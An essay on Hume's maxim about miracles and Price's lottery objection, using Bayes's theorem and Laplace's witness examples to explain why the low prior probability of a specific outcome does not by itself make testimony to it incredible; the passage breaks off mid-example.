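# Why low probability of a specific outcome does not make a claim extraordinary

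## Hume's maxim and Price's lottery objection

A lottery result is the standard example of an event that is very improbable beforehand and yet easy to believe. In a draw of a million tickets, each has a one-in-a-million chance of winning. Readers accept the winning number printed in a newspaper, and the report is plainly enough evidence, although newspapers make mistakes far more often than once in a million reports. Most people agree that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and many take "extraordinary" to mean "very improbable", but on that reading the winning number would need much better evidence than a newspaper report.

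Philosophers have argued over such cases since the eighteenth century. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) published a rule for weighing testimony against the improbability of what it reports, and the Welsh minister and mathematician Richard Price (1723–1791) attacked the rule with examples from newspapers and lotteries. They were arguing about miracles, but the same question arises outside religion whenever people dismiss a detailed story, about the past or about the future of artificial intelligence, because they think any story so specific must be very unlikely.

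### Hume's rule for testimony

In *Of Miracles*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume argues that people trust witnesses only because they have found that reports usually match the facts. People also learn from experience how often events of a given sort occur. When a witness reports a rare event, these two kinds of experience conflict, and Hume says to subtract the weaker from the stronger and believe the stronger side with whatever force remains. For example, a hundred observations against fifty leave a doubtful expectation, while a hundred against one leave a fairly strong one.

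Hume concludes that testimony loses force as evidence when the reported fact is out of the ordinary, and that the loss is "greater or less, in proportion as the fact is more or less unusual". The philosopher of science John Earman calls this the "diminution principle" in *Hume's Abject Failure*. Hume cites a Roman saying about a story too incredible to believe even from Cato, who was famous for his honesty. The principle applies to anything unusual, and miracles, which Hume defines as violations of the laws of nature, are the extreme case.

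Hume's maxim is that "no testimony is sufficient to establish a miracle" unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact, which it endeavours to establish". When someone claims to have seen a dead man restored to life, Hume asks whether it is more probable that the witness is lying or mistaken, or that the event really happened. He rejects whichever is the greater miracle.

Hume's maxim sounds sensible, and it is easy to turn into a rule for all reports: compare the improbability of the event with the improbability of a false report, and believe whichever is less improbable. Price read Hume this way. Hume's wording leaves open whether one should estimate the chance of a falsehood before or after hearing the witness's report, and his defenders have used this ambiguity to defend him. Price also thought Hume was ruling out belief in miracles on testimony altogether. Earman doubts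 that Hume meant to do so in the first part of the essay, since Hume would then have had no use for a maxim stating when testimony suffices, but Earman grants that the text is ambiguous.

### The probability terms

We need a few terms from probability theory to explain what is wrong with the simple comparison. Suppose a driver gets a text message from a neighbour saying that the driver's car is in the street with its headlights on, and that this driver forgets the lights one evening in 200. The *prior probability* of the claim is how probable it is before we take the report into account, which here is 1 in 200. The *posterior probability* is how probable the claim is after we take the report into account.

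The neighbour is careless, and one in ten of her messages is wrong, mostly the ones about shop hours and football. That proportion, taken over all her reports, is her *error rate*. But she would hardly ever send this particular message on an evening when the lights were off, since she would have to mistake the car or be playing a joke. Suppose she would do so on one such evening in 10,000. This is the *false-report probability*, the probability that she would send this particular report if it were false, and it can be far smaller than the error rate.

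Suppose, finally, that when the lights really are on she notices and writes half the time. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here that is one half divided by one in 10,000, or 5,000. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability on new evidence, then takes a simple form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

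The prior odds are 1 to 199. Multiplying by 5,000 gives about 25 to 1 in favour, a posterior probability of roughly 96 per cent. The figures are invented, but the case is ordinary. A driver who instead compared the one in 200 chance that the lights were on with the neighbour's error rate of one in ten would wrongly conclude that the neighbour was probably mistaken. The correct calculation does not use that error rate.

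### Price and Bayes

The theorem is named after Thomas Bayes, who like Price was a Protestant minister outside the Church of England, though Earman points out that later writers gave it the form known today. Bayes left a manuscript on how to infer an unknown chance from repeated trials. He died in April 1761, leaving Price £100 in his will, and Price spent much of the next two years preparing the manuscript for publication. The Royal Society heard it in December 1763. Price later wrote an important early work on actuarial science and a pamphlet against George III's policy in America, and Earman judges that the American colonists knew him better than they knew Hume.

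Price may have intended from the start to use Bayes's paper against Hume. The journal printed it under a bland heading about "the Doctrine of Chances". Stigler (2013), in *The True Title of Bayes's Essay*, drew attention to the separate copies that Price ordered for distribution, which are titled *A Method of Calculating the Exact Probability of All Conclusions founded on Induction*. This title overstates what the paper achieves, but it would suit someone who meant to use the paper against Hume. When Price did attack Hume, in the fourth of his *Four Dissertations* (1767), he cited the paper by that title. The case for Price's motive is therefore fairly good. Stigler allows that it is conjecture that Bayes himself was writing against Hume, because the paper does not mention the subject and most of Bayes's notes are lost.

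Price says that he wrote the dissertation chiefly to point out a "fundamental error" in Hume, the assumption that if an event was more improbable beforehand than the testimony is probable, the improbability "destroys" the testimony. A single ordinary witness is enough to show that this assumption is wrong. Stigler describes the dissertation's main point as the power of many independent witnesses to outweigh a great improbability. Price does remark on the agreement of independent witnesses in a note, but Stigler's description is hard to square with Price's text, which Earman reprints from the second edition.

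### The newspaper and the lottery

Price observes that newspapers mostly report uncommon events. Suppose a newspaper that is right two times in three reports nine such events, such as someone being alive in his hundredth year, lightning killing a man, or a woman giving birth to triplets. Each event is rarer than an error by the newspaper, which gets one report in three wrong. A reader who follows Hume's rule, as Price understands it, must therefore reject all nine reports, as if the newspaper were never right, even though six of them will be true.

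Price admits that his conclusion is "so plainly true as to be trifling", but it depends on the newspaper having earned its record on uncommon items like these. We could infer little about its reports of triplets from a record earned on grain prices and the arrival of ships. Price includes this condition by supposing that the newspaper has been right two times in three "in cases where there were great odds against an event". His argument is only as strong as the similarity between the past reports and the new one, so someone could accept it for triplets and lightning without accepting it for a man raised from the dead.

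Price gives a similar example with a die. A witness who is wrong as often as he is right reports that a particular side came up twice in two throws, against odds of 35 to 1. Price holds that the report makes this an even chance, and that it would be absurd to give the witness no weight merely because he is right only half the time. The exact probability depends on how the witness's mistakes are spread over the other possible results, a problem the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace later worked out for lotteries.

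Then comes what Price calls "a higher case". He imagines a lottery in which every ticket comes out of the wheel in turn, so that the result is a complete order of tickets and not a single winner. In a note he gives the number of possible orders for 50,000 tickets:

1 × 2 × 3 × … × 50,000

Written out in full, this number has more than 213,000 digits. A million has seven. The prior probability of any one order is one divided by that number, and still, Price writes, "the most common testimony is sufficient to put us out of doubt about it". No witness has ever had an error rate anywhere near so small. If the maxim means what Price took it to mean, then nobody could reasonably believe any report of how such a lottery had gone. Even a person standing in the hall would be no better off, because human eyesight also fails more often than that. Price adds that the tickets were just as likely to come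 out in numerical order, from 1 to 50,000, as in whatever order they did come out. (He knew that people would hear a report of the numerical order with more suspicion, and thought that they could have good reason to.)

Price argues that ordinary facts, like lottery results, are very improbable before there is any evidence for them. For example, a local newspaper might report that a certain widow sold a certain house on a certain Tuesday for £412. Anyone who had merely imagined that sale, without evidence, would have been nearly certain that it had not happened, but the report is enough to make it credible. According to Price, it is very common for "the slightest testimony to overcome an almost infinite improbability", and he asks what people would think of someone who refused to believe any account of a fact more uncommon than a false report. To be consistent, such a person would have to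 reject most ordinary news and most of history.

The observation was not wholly new. Bishop Joseph Butler had claimed in his *Analogy of Religion*, published before Hume's essay, that there is a presumption of "millions to one" against the story of Caesar before any proof of it, and that almost any proof overcomes it. George Campbell quoted the passage in his reply to Hume, *A Dissertation on Miracles* (1762), and added the case of a ferry that has made two thousand safe crossings before a stranger earnestly reports that he has just watched it sink. Campbell thought it obvious that the stranger's word is probable evidence of the loss, despite the two thousand safe crossings. Price added to this by identifying the comparison behind the mistake and putting numbers to it.

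### Hume's response

Hume took the criticism well. In a letter to Price, he thanked him for his civility, called his treatment of the controversy "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid", and asked for more time to weigh it. It is not known whether he ever reached a verdict.

A change in the text of *Of Miracles* may be a clue to Price's influence on Hume. In early editions Hume denied that testimony for any kind of miracle "can ever possibly amount to" a probability, let alone a proof. He later wrote only that no such testimony "has ever amounted to" a probability. The later claim is considerably weaker, since it covers only the testimony given so far. Earman dates the change to the 1768 edition, a year after Price's book, but stops short of crediting Price. Hume had already qualified the strong claim in a 1748 footnote, which limited it to miracles offered as the foundation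 of a religion, and Earman calls the situation unclear.

The date may also be wrong. The editorial notes to Hume's text in Earman's own volume record the older wording only for the editions lettered E and F, which appear to be the first two. If those notes are correct, Hume softened the sentence before Price published anything on miracles, so the change is not evidence that Price's lottery objection persuaded him.

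### A million entrants and one winner

Hambourger gave the objection a simpler modern form in *Belief in Miracles and Hume's Essay* (1980). He attributes to Hume a "principle of relative likelihood". Under this principle, one judges testimony for an improbable claim by weighing the probability of the claim, considered by itself, against the probability that the informants are lying or mistaken. If a lie or a mistake is at least as probable, the testimony does not make the claim more likely than not.

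Suppose that a lottery has a million entrants, each with the same chance of winning, and that the *New York Times* errs once in every 10,000 reports. The newspaper names Smith as the winner. Smith's winning, considered by itself, has a probability of one in a million, so an error by the newspaper is a hundred times as probable. By the principle of relative likelihood, therefore, nobody should believe that Smith won.

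The same two numbers would have applied if the newspaper had named Jones or any of the other 999,998 entrants. A reader who followed the principle would therefore disbelieve the report no matter whom it named, while agreeing that somebody had won and that the newspaper is right 9,999 times in 10,000. Over 10,000 such lotteries, this reader would reject about 9,999 correct reports to avoid a single false one.

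The newspaper's error rate of one in 10,000 is the chance that it gets the winner wrong in any way, while one in a million is the chance of one exact result, so the two figures should not be compared. The relevant figure for Smith is the false-report probability, the chance that the newspaper would have printed Smith's name, out of all the names it might have printed, if somebody else had won. The example does not give this probability, but we would expect it to be very small unless something made the newspaper prone to print Smith's name in particular.

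In *Hume, Miracles and Lotteries*, Coleman defends Hume against this example by reading him as measuring an event's probability by how well it conforms to the known laws of nature. Smith's lottery win conforms to them. If that is what Hume meant, the improbability of one ticket winning out of a million does not count against a report of the win, but we still need to say what kind of improbability would. Readers of Price's newspaper also believe its reports of triplets and a death by lightning, which are rare in a way that Smith's win is not. If a prior probability of one in a million is not enough to make a claim extraordinary, and neither is one divided by a number of 213,000 digits, then "extraordinary" has to mean something other than having a low prior probability.

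## Why a reported winning number is credible

If a newspaper gets a lottery result wrong, it is very unlikely to name Smith as the winner by mistake. As the lottery grows, the chance of that error falls at the same rate as Smith's chance of winning. The two effects cancel, so a report that Smith won deserves as much confidence as the newspaper's lottery results in general. Laplace worked through the arithmetic early in the nineteenth century.

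### Laplace's witness

Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), imagines an urn containing a thousand numbers. Someone draws one, and a witness who lies one time in ten announces that it was number 79. Laplace assumes for now that the witness saw the number correctly and that, if he is lying, he had no reason to prefer one wrong number to another. He asks how probable it is that 79 was drawn.

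The announcement could have come about in two ways. If it is true, then the draw produced 79, which has a probability of 1/1000, and the witness told the truth, which has a probability of 9/10:

1/1000 × 9/10 = 9/10,000

If it is false, then the draw produced some other number (999/1000), the witness lied (1/10), and out of the 999 numbers that he could have lied with, he happened to pick 79 (1/999):

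999/1000 × 1/10 × 1/999 = 1/10,000

The true announcement is nine times as probable as the false one, so the posterior probability that 79 came out is 9/10. This matches how often the witness is right, even though the prior probability of 79 was only one in a thousand.

In 10,000 such draws, we expect number 79 to come out ten times, and the witness to announce it correctly nine of those times. Some other number comes out in the remaining 9,990 draws, and he lies about 999 of them. His lies are spread over all the numbers in the urn, so on average only one of them is "79". Nine of the ten announcements of 79 are therefore true.

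The witness's error rate is 1/10, but his false-report probability for number 79 is 1/10 times 1/999, or 1/9,990. The likelihood ratio is 9/10 divided by 1/9,990, which is 8,991. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by 8,991 gives posterior odds of 9 to 1, the same answer as before.

### Any number of tickets

Nothing in this calculation depends on there being a thousand numbers. Suppose that there are n equally likely numbers and that a source has an error rate of e, with its errors spread evenly over the wrong numbers. Then:

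- the prior odds of any one number are 1/(n−1)
- the probability of the report, if it is true, is 1−e
- the false-report probability is e/(n−1)
- the likelihood ratio is (1−e) ÷ e/(n−1), which is (1−e)(n−1)/e

Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives

1/(n−1) × (1−e)(n−1)/e = (1−e)/e

The n−1 in the prior odds cancels the n−1 in the likelihood ratio. The posterior odds are therefore the ratio of the source's correct reports to its incorrect ones, and the posterior probability is 1−e whatever the size of the lottery. The following figures are for a source that is wrong once in 100 reports.

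| Numbers in the draw | Prior probability | False-report probability | Likelihood ratio | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | 99 | 99% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 900 | 891 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 99,900 | 98,901 | 99% |
| 13,983,816 | 1 in 13,983,816 | about 1 in 1.4 billion | about 1.38 billion | 99% |

The same formula gives the answer to two cases from the last section. If the *New York Times* errs once in 10,000 reports and its errors do not favour any entrant, the probability that Smith won is 9,999 in 10,000. Price's answer of an even chance for the two throws of a die is also correct, provided the witness's mistakes are spread evenly over the other 35 possible results.

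In a fair lottery, testimony to a one-in-a-million result is no weaker than testimony to a one-in-ten result, though Hume's diminution principle implies that it should be. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, grants that a witness often becomes less credible by testifying to something improbable, but holds that a fair lottery is different, since any one result is improbable only because it is so specific.

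A source's report can count as evidence even if the source is usually wrong. Laplace notes that when a number is drawn from an urn holding only two, a witness who is right four times in ten lowers the probability of the number he announces from 1/2 to 4/10. With three numbers, any witness who is right more than one time in three raises the probability. With a thousand numbers, a witness who is wrong nine times out of ten still raises it a hundredfold, from 1/1000 to 1/10, though we shouldn't believe him.

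So far the witness has been able to lie but not to misread the ticket. Laplace allows for both in *De la probabilité des témoignages*, a chapter of his technical treatise on probability. He writes p for the probability that the witness does not try to deceive and r for the probability that he is not mistaken, and finds that the probability of the announced ticket is

pr + (1−p)(1−r)/(n−1)

The second term is the probability that the witness misreads the ticket, lies about what he thinks he saw, and names the right ticket by accident. With a thousand tickets, and with p and r both at 9/10, the first term is 81 per cent and the second is about one in 100,000. Together they give the probability that the witness names the right ticket, for whatever reason, so the posterior probability is still one minus the error rate.

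### Six numbers from 49

In many national lotteries, a machine draws six balls out of 49, and the order doesn't matter, so there are 13,983,816 possible combinations. Suppose a newspaper prints one of them as last night's result, and that the newspaper misreports one lottery result in a hundred.

If the printed combination came out, the probability that the newspaper would print it is 99 per cent. If another combination came out, that probability is 1 per cent divided by 13,983,815, or about one in 1.4 billion. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.38 billion. The prior odds that the printed combination would come out were about 1 to 14 million, so the posterior odds are 99 to 1, and the reader should be 99 per cent sure of the result.

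An easy mistake in applying Bayes's theorem here is to use the newspaper's 1 per cent error rate as the probability that it would report this particular number if that number had not won. The likelihood ratio would then be 99 per cent divided by 1 per cent, or 99, and the posterior odds that the report is true would be 99 to 13,983,815, a probability of about 0.0007 per cent, or one in 141,000. A reader who believed this figure would be practically certain that the newspaper had printed the wrong result, although it does so only once in a hundred times.

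The 1 per cent is the newspaper's total chance of printing any of the 13,983,815 wrong combinations, so each of them can have only a tiny share of it. If each had the full 1 per cent, the newspaper would print about 140,000 wrong results, on average, for a single draw, but it prints only one result per draw.

The mistake is natural because it is harmless when a report can be wrong in only one way. With two possible outcomes, as in the first row of the table, the error rate equals the false-report probability. The two differ when there are more outcomes. For example, if a source with a 1 per cent error rate reports that ticket 267 has won a lottery of 10,000 tickets, the false-report probability is about one in a million, because a false report could have named any of the 9,999 losing tickets.

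Reppert (1998), in *Hume on Miracles, Frequencies, and Prior Probabilities*, explains the result without separating true reports from false ones. He imagines the *Arizona Republic* reporting that he has won a lottery with a million entrants. His chance of winning is one in a million, but his chance of being named as the winner, rightly or wrongly, is about equally small. Bayes's theorem, in the form that Reppert uses, multiplies the prior probability of a claim by the probability of the report if the claim is true, and divides by the overall probability of the report. For the 6-from-49 lottery, that is

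1/13,983,816 × 99/100 ÷ 1/13,983,816 = 99/100

The winning number was unlikely to be drawn, but before the draw it was just as unlikely that the newspaper would print that particular number, which it did. The second improbability offsets the first, so it is a mistake to count only the first against the report.

### When a second source agrees

If a second source independently gives the same number, the size of the lottery no longer cancels out, and a larger lottery makes the report more credible. Laplace considers an urn of a hundred numbers and two witnesses, one who tells the truth nine times in ten and one who does so seven times in ten. Both announce that number 2 was drawn. If they are wrong, both must have lied, and each must have picked number 2 from the 99 numbers that were not drawn. Laplace calculates that the probability that number 2 was drawn is 2,079 in 2,080.

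If the urn had held only the numbers 1 and 2, the same two witnesses would have made the probability that the report was true only 21 in 22. There would be only one false number to report, so two liars would have to name the same one. With a hundred numbers, two liars would have to pick the same one of 99 false numbers, so the witnesses' agreement is much better evidence that they are both telling the truth. A more specific report is therefore easier to establish beyond doubt with a second witness.

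For the 6-from-49 lottery, this means that if two independent newspapers, each wrong once in a hundred times, print the same combination, the odds are about 137 billion to 1 that it is correct. Nobody should take that number literally, because newspapers usually get lottery results from the lottery's own announcement, and a mistake there would appear in both. Laplace similarly warns that agreement between two witnesses counts for much less if they could hear each other.

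### Why strong evidence is common

Every day, people come across evidence nearly as strong as a likelihood ratio of 1.38 billion. In *Strong Evidence is Common* (2021), Mark Xu gives the example of telling someone his name. He guesses that the other person would then have happily accepted a bet at 20 to 1 that his driver's licence said "Mark Xu". He puts the prior odds that a given person has that name at 1 to 1,000,000, which he calls generous. Moving from those odds to 20 to 1 requires a likelihood ratio of 20 million.

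Xu describes this as roughly 24 bits of evidence. Bits measure evidence on a logarithmic scale, which the Alignment Forum's entry on *amount of evidence* recommends as convenient. Each bit doubles the odds. Doubling 24 times multiplies them by about 16.8 million, so Xu's figure is right. The newspaper's report of the lottery result provides about 30 bits.

Xu infers the strength of the evidence from how confident people are, which would prove little if people were much too ready to believe strangers. But we can also calculate its strength directly, as with the lottery. Suppose that one stranger in 21 gives a false name, and that "Mark Xu" is no more common among false names than among real ones. The false-report probability is then one in 21 million, the likelihood ratio is 20 million, and the posterior odds are 20 to 1. To justify the bet, the listener only has to assume that about 95 per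 cent of strangers give their real names, which seems cautious if anything.

The strength of the evidence comes mostly from the number of names that a person could have given. The likelihood ratio is (1−e)/e multiplied by n−1. The first factor reflects the source's reliability and might be 20 or 100 for an ordinary source. The second is the number of alternatives the report rules out. A report that picks out one possibility from a million can therefore provide the extremely strong evidence needed to single it out, even when the source is fairly unreliable.

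This is also why a single figure for a witness's reliability can be misleading. In *The Reliability of Witnesses and Testimony to the Miraculous*, Timothy and Lydia McGrew criticise an older formula, by the French mathematician Condorcet, that uses one such figure for each witness. They argue that it cannot represent many details that matter when someone testifies on a particular occasion, and they prefer Bayes factors, another name for likelihood ratios. The table above supports them, since the same newspaper with the same error rate has a likelihood ratio of 99 for one report and over a billion for another.

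People who estimate likelihood ratios by feel may find such numbers hard to accept. In an earlier post, *Three Things I've Learned About Bayes' Rule*, Xu admits that when he applies the rule explicitly, he tends to put the strength of the evidence between 1:100 and 100:1. He thinks this may be a sensible habit, because someone confused enough to need the calculation probably doesn't have very strong evidence. But the habit is a bad guide for lottery results. The mistaken ratio of 99 falls just inside Xu's usual range, while the correct one is more than ten million times its upper limit.

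Xu's other examples are less like a lottery. They include a Wikipedia page that gives a country's capital, a result from the mathematical software Mathematica, and a person who says "I can juggle". The first two pick out one answer from many. The juggling claim answers a yes-or-no question, so its strength as evidence has to come from how rarely people pretend to juggle, not from the number of possible answers.

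*Weak Evidence is Common*, a reply to Xu, collects cases where that help is missing and the source is also doubtful. Someone who says "I am not gay" gives only slight evidence, because many gay people would say the same. An answer of "correct" from ChatGPT to a complicated and unclear technical claim is also of little use. The reply accepts that strong evidence is common for questions with tiny priors and mostly honest sources, such as people's names, and warns only against extending the lesson too far. This seems right, because Xu's title is true of reports that name one possibility among very many, but we can't assume it for yes-or-no reports.

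### What the result requires

The calculation assumes that a draw took place and produced exactly one of the n numbers. Most readers of a lottery result already know this and need the report only to learn which number it was. The error rate must also come from similar reports, as Price required in his newspaper example.

The source also needs access to the outcome, so that it would probably have reported a different number if a different number had come out. Peter Millican's *Hume, Miracles, and Probabilities*, a reply to Earman, gives an example of a source without this access. "Psychic Sam" is a fraud who advertises predictions for local lotteries in many weekly newspapers. The narrator buys the last ticket sold in one of these lotteries, number 3247, so his chance of winning is one in 3,247. Since 9,999 tickets were originally available, the chance that Sam will have predicted this ticket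 is about one in 9,999.

If Sam names ticket 3247, his false-report probability is very low, but his prediction is no evidence that the ticket will win. He was just as likely to name it if it was going to lose, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the narrator's chance of winning remains one in 3,247. Millican points out that, on one reading of Hume's maxim, the prediction would still pass as credible testimony, because the narrator is more likely to win than Sam is to make that prediction. A low false-report probability is therefore not enough, and the source must also be much more likely to make the report when it is true than when it is false.

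Laplace also requires that the errors be spread over the alternatives. He says this can fail if the witness has a motive to announce one ticket rather than another, or if some tickets look more like the drawn ticket than others and so are easier to confuse with it. He considers it very difficult to fit all such considerations into a formula.

Resemblance does less damage than one might expect. Suppose that whenever the newspaper makes a mistake in the 6-from-49 lottery, it gets five numbers right and misprints the sixth. Each combination then has only 258 others that the newspaper could print in its place, and its errors are nowhere near evenly spread over the 14 million. But a false report of a given combination can now arise only if one of its 258 neighbours came out, which is very unlikely, and the newspaper must then make the one misprint in 258 that produces the combination in question:

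258/13,983,815 × 1/100 × 1/258 = 1/100 ÷ 13,983,815

The 258s cancel, so the false-report probability is the same as before. The result depends on whether the source's false reports, taken over all the draws, give the reported number more often than others. Similar-looking tickets do not cause this if all tickets have about the same number of lookalikes. But a witness with a stake in one particular number can falsely report it more often than others, and then the posterior probability may be far below 1−e.

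Finally, the calculation applies only if the report did not reach the reader because of the number it gives. This condition is met when someone reads the same newspaper after every draw, because they see the result whatever it is. But suppose a friend searched hundreds of newspapers for one that printed the friend's own ticket number, and showed the reader only that one. The relevant probability would then be that of finding such a misprint in any of them, which is much higher than the chance that one particular newspaper would print it. Psychic Sam also relies on this kind of selection. He plans to publicise a single success and hopes that nobody will notice the discreet advertisements that failed.

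## When improbability does weaken a report

A report of the winning number in a fair lottery is credible because a mistaken witness could name any of many wrong numbers and favours none of them. A low prior probability does count against a report, sometimes heavily, when the witness favours a particular answer or when only one wrong answer is possible.

We can cover all these cases by writing the false-report probability as a product:

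false-report probability = e × q

As before, e is the source's error rate. The new factor, q, is the chance that an error by this source takes this particular form. If the source is right with probability 1−e whatever has happened, Bayes's theorem gives

posterior odds = (1−e)/e × (prior odds)/q

Let q be the chance that a source who gets the result wrong names a particular outcome, given that this outcome did not occur. If q equals the outcome's prior odds, the two cancel and the report is as credible as the source's record of accuracy. This is the case in a fair lottery with n tickets, where both are 1/(n−1). If q is larger than the prior odds, the report is less credible than that record.

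### One prior probability, three answers

Laplace compares three reports of outcomes that each have a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, all from witnesses who lie one time in ten. In the first, a witness with no favourite number announces that 79 was drawn. In the second, the witness has bet heavily on 79 and expects news of a win to improve his credit, and Laplace supposes that he would pick 79 for one lie in nine. In the third, the urn holds 999 black balls and one white, and the witness announces that the white ball was drawn.

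| Report | q | False-report probability | Likelihood ratio | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number 79, from a witness with no favourite | 1/999 | 1/9,990 | 8,991 | 9/10 |
| Number 79, from a witness who has bet on it | 1/9 | 1/90 | 81 | 9/120, or 7.5% |
| The white ball among 999 black ones | 1 | 1/10 | 9 | 9/1008, or about 0.9% |

Over 10,000 draws, each of these witnesses makes the announcement truthfully nine times. The witness with no favourite also makes it falsely once, the one with the bet 111 times, and the one who reports the white ball 999 times. They have the same error rate and report equally improbable outcomes, so the difference comes entirely from q.

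Laplace adds that the bet also makes the witness more eager to announce 79 when it is drawn, but this hardly improves his credibility. Even if he always announced it when it was drawn, the posterior probability that his report is true would rise only to 10/121, or about 8 per cent. Much weaker favouritism would still undermine the report, which is more likely false than true if he picks 79 for more than one lie in 111.

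A report of the white ball is less credible because a liar who has seen a black ball can only say "white". Nearly all the balls are black, so nearly every lie will be a report of white. In an urn of a million balls, a report of the white one has a posterior probability of only 9 in 1,000,008, while a report of number 79 from a million numbers would still be 90 per cent likely to be true.

Suppose the white ball also carries the number 79, and the black balls carry the other numbers. "Number 79 came out" and "the white ball came out" then describe the same event. A witness who reads out numbers deserves 90 per cent confidence when he reports it, but a witness who only reports colours deserves less than 1 per cent. They use different *partitions*, or ways of dividing the possibilities into exclusive alternatives, with a thousand alternatives for the first witness and two for the second.

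Laplace also uses the witness with a favourite against an argument of Blaise Pascal's, which the mathematician John Craig had put into geometrical form. In this argument, witnesses report that God has promised infinitely many happy lives to those who obey, so obedience seems worthwhile however improbable the report is. Laplace compares these witnesses to someone who announces the highest number in an urn and has a strong interest in doing so. If half of his lies would name the highest number, q stays at 1/2 however many numbers there are, and his credibility shrinks about as fast as the promise grows. With an error rate of one in ten, a promise of a million lives has a probability of at most about 1 in 50,000, which makes it worth about 20 lives, and a promise of a billion is worth no more. The comparison assumes that every number of lives was equally probable beforehand, which a believer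 could reject.

### Price's mistake

Price claimed that improbability as such never makes testimony less able to report the truth. He imagines an honest witness whose senses deceive him one time in ten. The witness reports that someone reached into a heap of white and black balls in the dark and took out a black one. According to Price, the report makes this 9 to 1 probable whether the heap of 100 had 33 black balls in it, or ten, or one. The formula gives different answers:

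| Black balls in the heap of 100 | Price's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 90% | 82% |
| 10 | 90% | 50% |
| 1 | 90% | 8% |

Price reasoned that a man's eyesight gets no worse when black balls are rare, so the same proportion of his reports must be true. That is correct for his reports as a whole. In a thousand draws from the heap with one black ball, we expect him to be right 900 times. But we also expect him to say "white" 892 times and be wrong once, and to say "black" 108 times and be wrong 99 times. Almost all his mistakes are reports of "black" because almost every ball he sees is white.

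Price treats the heap of balls and dice with six or a thousand sides as if they raised the same problem. He is right about the dice if a witness who misreads one is equally likely to report any of the wrong faces. Earman concludes that Price was wrong in general, even about honest witnesses. For the white ball among 999 black ones, Earman finds that the posterior probability is 1 in 112 if the witness misperceives the colour one time in ten, the same as for Laplace's liar. If the witness has both faults, each one time in ten and independently of the other, the probability falls to about 1 in 220.

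Laplace rejects a similar argument, which he attributes to unnamed authors. They thought that a witness sees an extraordinary fact as clearly as an ordinary one, so we should believe him equally about both. Price argues this way when he remarks that our senses can judge a man eight feet tall as well as one of five or six feet. They can, but we also need to know how often people report an eight-foot man after seeing a shorter one, compared with how often eight-foot men turn up.

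Price's answer of 9 to 1 would be correct if the witness had been right nine times in ten when he reported black balls from heaps like this one, because that record would already include the extra mistakes. Price's newspaper has a record of this kind. With the balls, however, Price starts from the witness's eyesight, which does not by itself justify the same conclusion.

### Suspicious numbers

Price did think that people are right to doubt some improbable reports, mostly because of the risk of deceit. People may be tempted to tell a marvellous story for the attention. He held that an event always receives the full probability of the testimony for it, but that the nature of the event can make us doubt how probable the testimony was in the first place. In terms of the formula, a story's being marvellous can raise e, q or both, and the posterior probability depends on their product. He gives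 three lottery examples, which are much stronger than the heap of balls example.

In one lottery example, we hear which ticket was drawn first. Price says that we would believe a report of number 1500 immediately but hesitate over number 1, although they were equally likely to be drawn. Suppose that there are 50,000 tickets and that the source is wrong once in 100 reports. If false reports are equally likely to name any wrong ticket, either report has a 99 per cent chance of being true. But number 1 makes a better story, so suppose that one false report in ten names it. A report of number 1 then has only a 2 per cent chance of being true. Even if just one false report in 500 names number 1, the chance is about 50 per cent. In both cases, a report of number 1500 still has a 99 per cent chance of being true.

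In another example, a man says he was passing through Guildhall during a lottery and heard his age, the day of the month and the year drawn together. Price thinks we would scarcely believe him. If the man only told us the numbers, and we discovered the coincidence ourselves, we would have as much reason to believe him as if there had been no coincidence. This seems right if the man had not noticed the coincidence. But a man knows his own age, and a practical joker might well leave the coincidence for his listeners to find, so the man's silence about it is only weak evidence that he missed it.

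Price's example of a wager avoids this difficulty. A group of people bet that a particular number will be drawn first. Someone who knows about the bet, but has no stake in it, comes in and says he heard that number drawn. Price says that he would not easily be believed, whereas a stranger who knew nothing of the bet would be. The number, the lottery and the listeners are the same in both versions, and the coincidence is just as striking, so the listeners' surprise is not what makes the report doubtful. A false report from the stranger would be no likelier to name this number than any other. Someone who knows about the bet has a reason to choose it if he wants to tease the group, so q is much larger for him.

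*Bayes, Hume, and Miracles* (Earman 1993) argues that a Humean case against miracle reports needs only this concession about deceit. Suppose a miracle has a prior probability of one in 100 million. A report can then make the miracle more likely than not only if the probability of a false report is below about one in 100 million. A defender of Hume can say that religious witnesses deceive themselves or others much more often than that. Earman finds this appealing as common sense, but he denies that probability theory establishes it for every possible witness, because the theory does not supply the probability of a false report.

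### Winners and newspapers

The same problem arises when someone says he has won a lottery himself. Suppose Smith, one of the million entrants in the earlier example, tells a colleague that he has won. Suppose also that one in 10,000 losing entrants falsely claims to have won, as a joke or after misreading the ticket. About 100 losers will then claim to have won, along with the one real winner. Without other evidence, the colleague should give Smith only about a 1 in 101 chance of being right.

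The newspaper that named Smith had the same error rate as ticket holders reporting their own results, but its mistakes could have named any of many people. A loser who misreports his result can only say that he won, so a lottery has good reason to check the ticket.

Newspapers can have a similar problem because they prefer uncommon stories. Suppose a local editor receives reports of 10,000 births. One is a correct report of triplets, and another is a report of triplets only because a message about a single birth was garbled. The editor prints only these two stories. Although 9,999 of the 10,000 reports are correct, half of the printed stories are false, because the editor left out thousands of correct but dull reports and kept the exciting mistake.

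A reader can rely on a newspaper's record of accuracy on uncommon stories, such as the record of Price's newspaper, without knowing how the editor chooses those stories. It would not be safe to rely instead on an error rate for everything the newsroom hears.

### How a report affects trust in the witness

An improbable report can also change our opinion of the person who makes it. The philosopher Robert Fogelin, who defends Hume, calls this the "reverse method". If a normally reliable source says President George W. Bush walked a tightrope over his swimming pool, most people will suspect a hoax or a misunderstood metaphor before they believe it. Fogelin thinks the event's improbability is enough to explain this reaction, and that miracle reports deserve at least as much suspicion.

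His main example is Henry, who tells dinner companions about running into famous people, such as Woody Allen in a bookshop and Desmond Tutu on a flight to London. Each story is believable by itself, but after hearing many of them, nobody believes any. In *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, McGrew gives each meeting a prior probability of 1 per cent, and gives the same prior to Henry's being an extravagant liar. If a meeting happened, or if Henry is a liar, there is an 80 per cent chance that he tells the story. Otherwise he never tells it.

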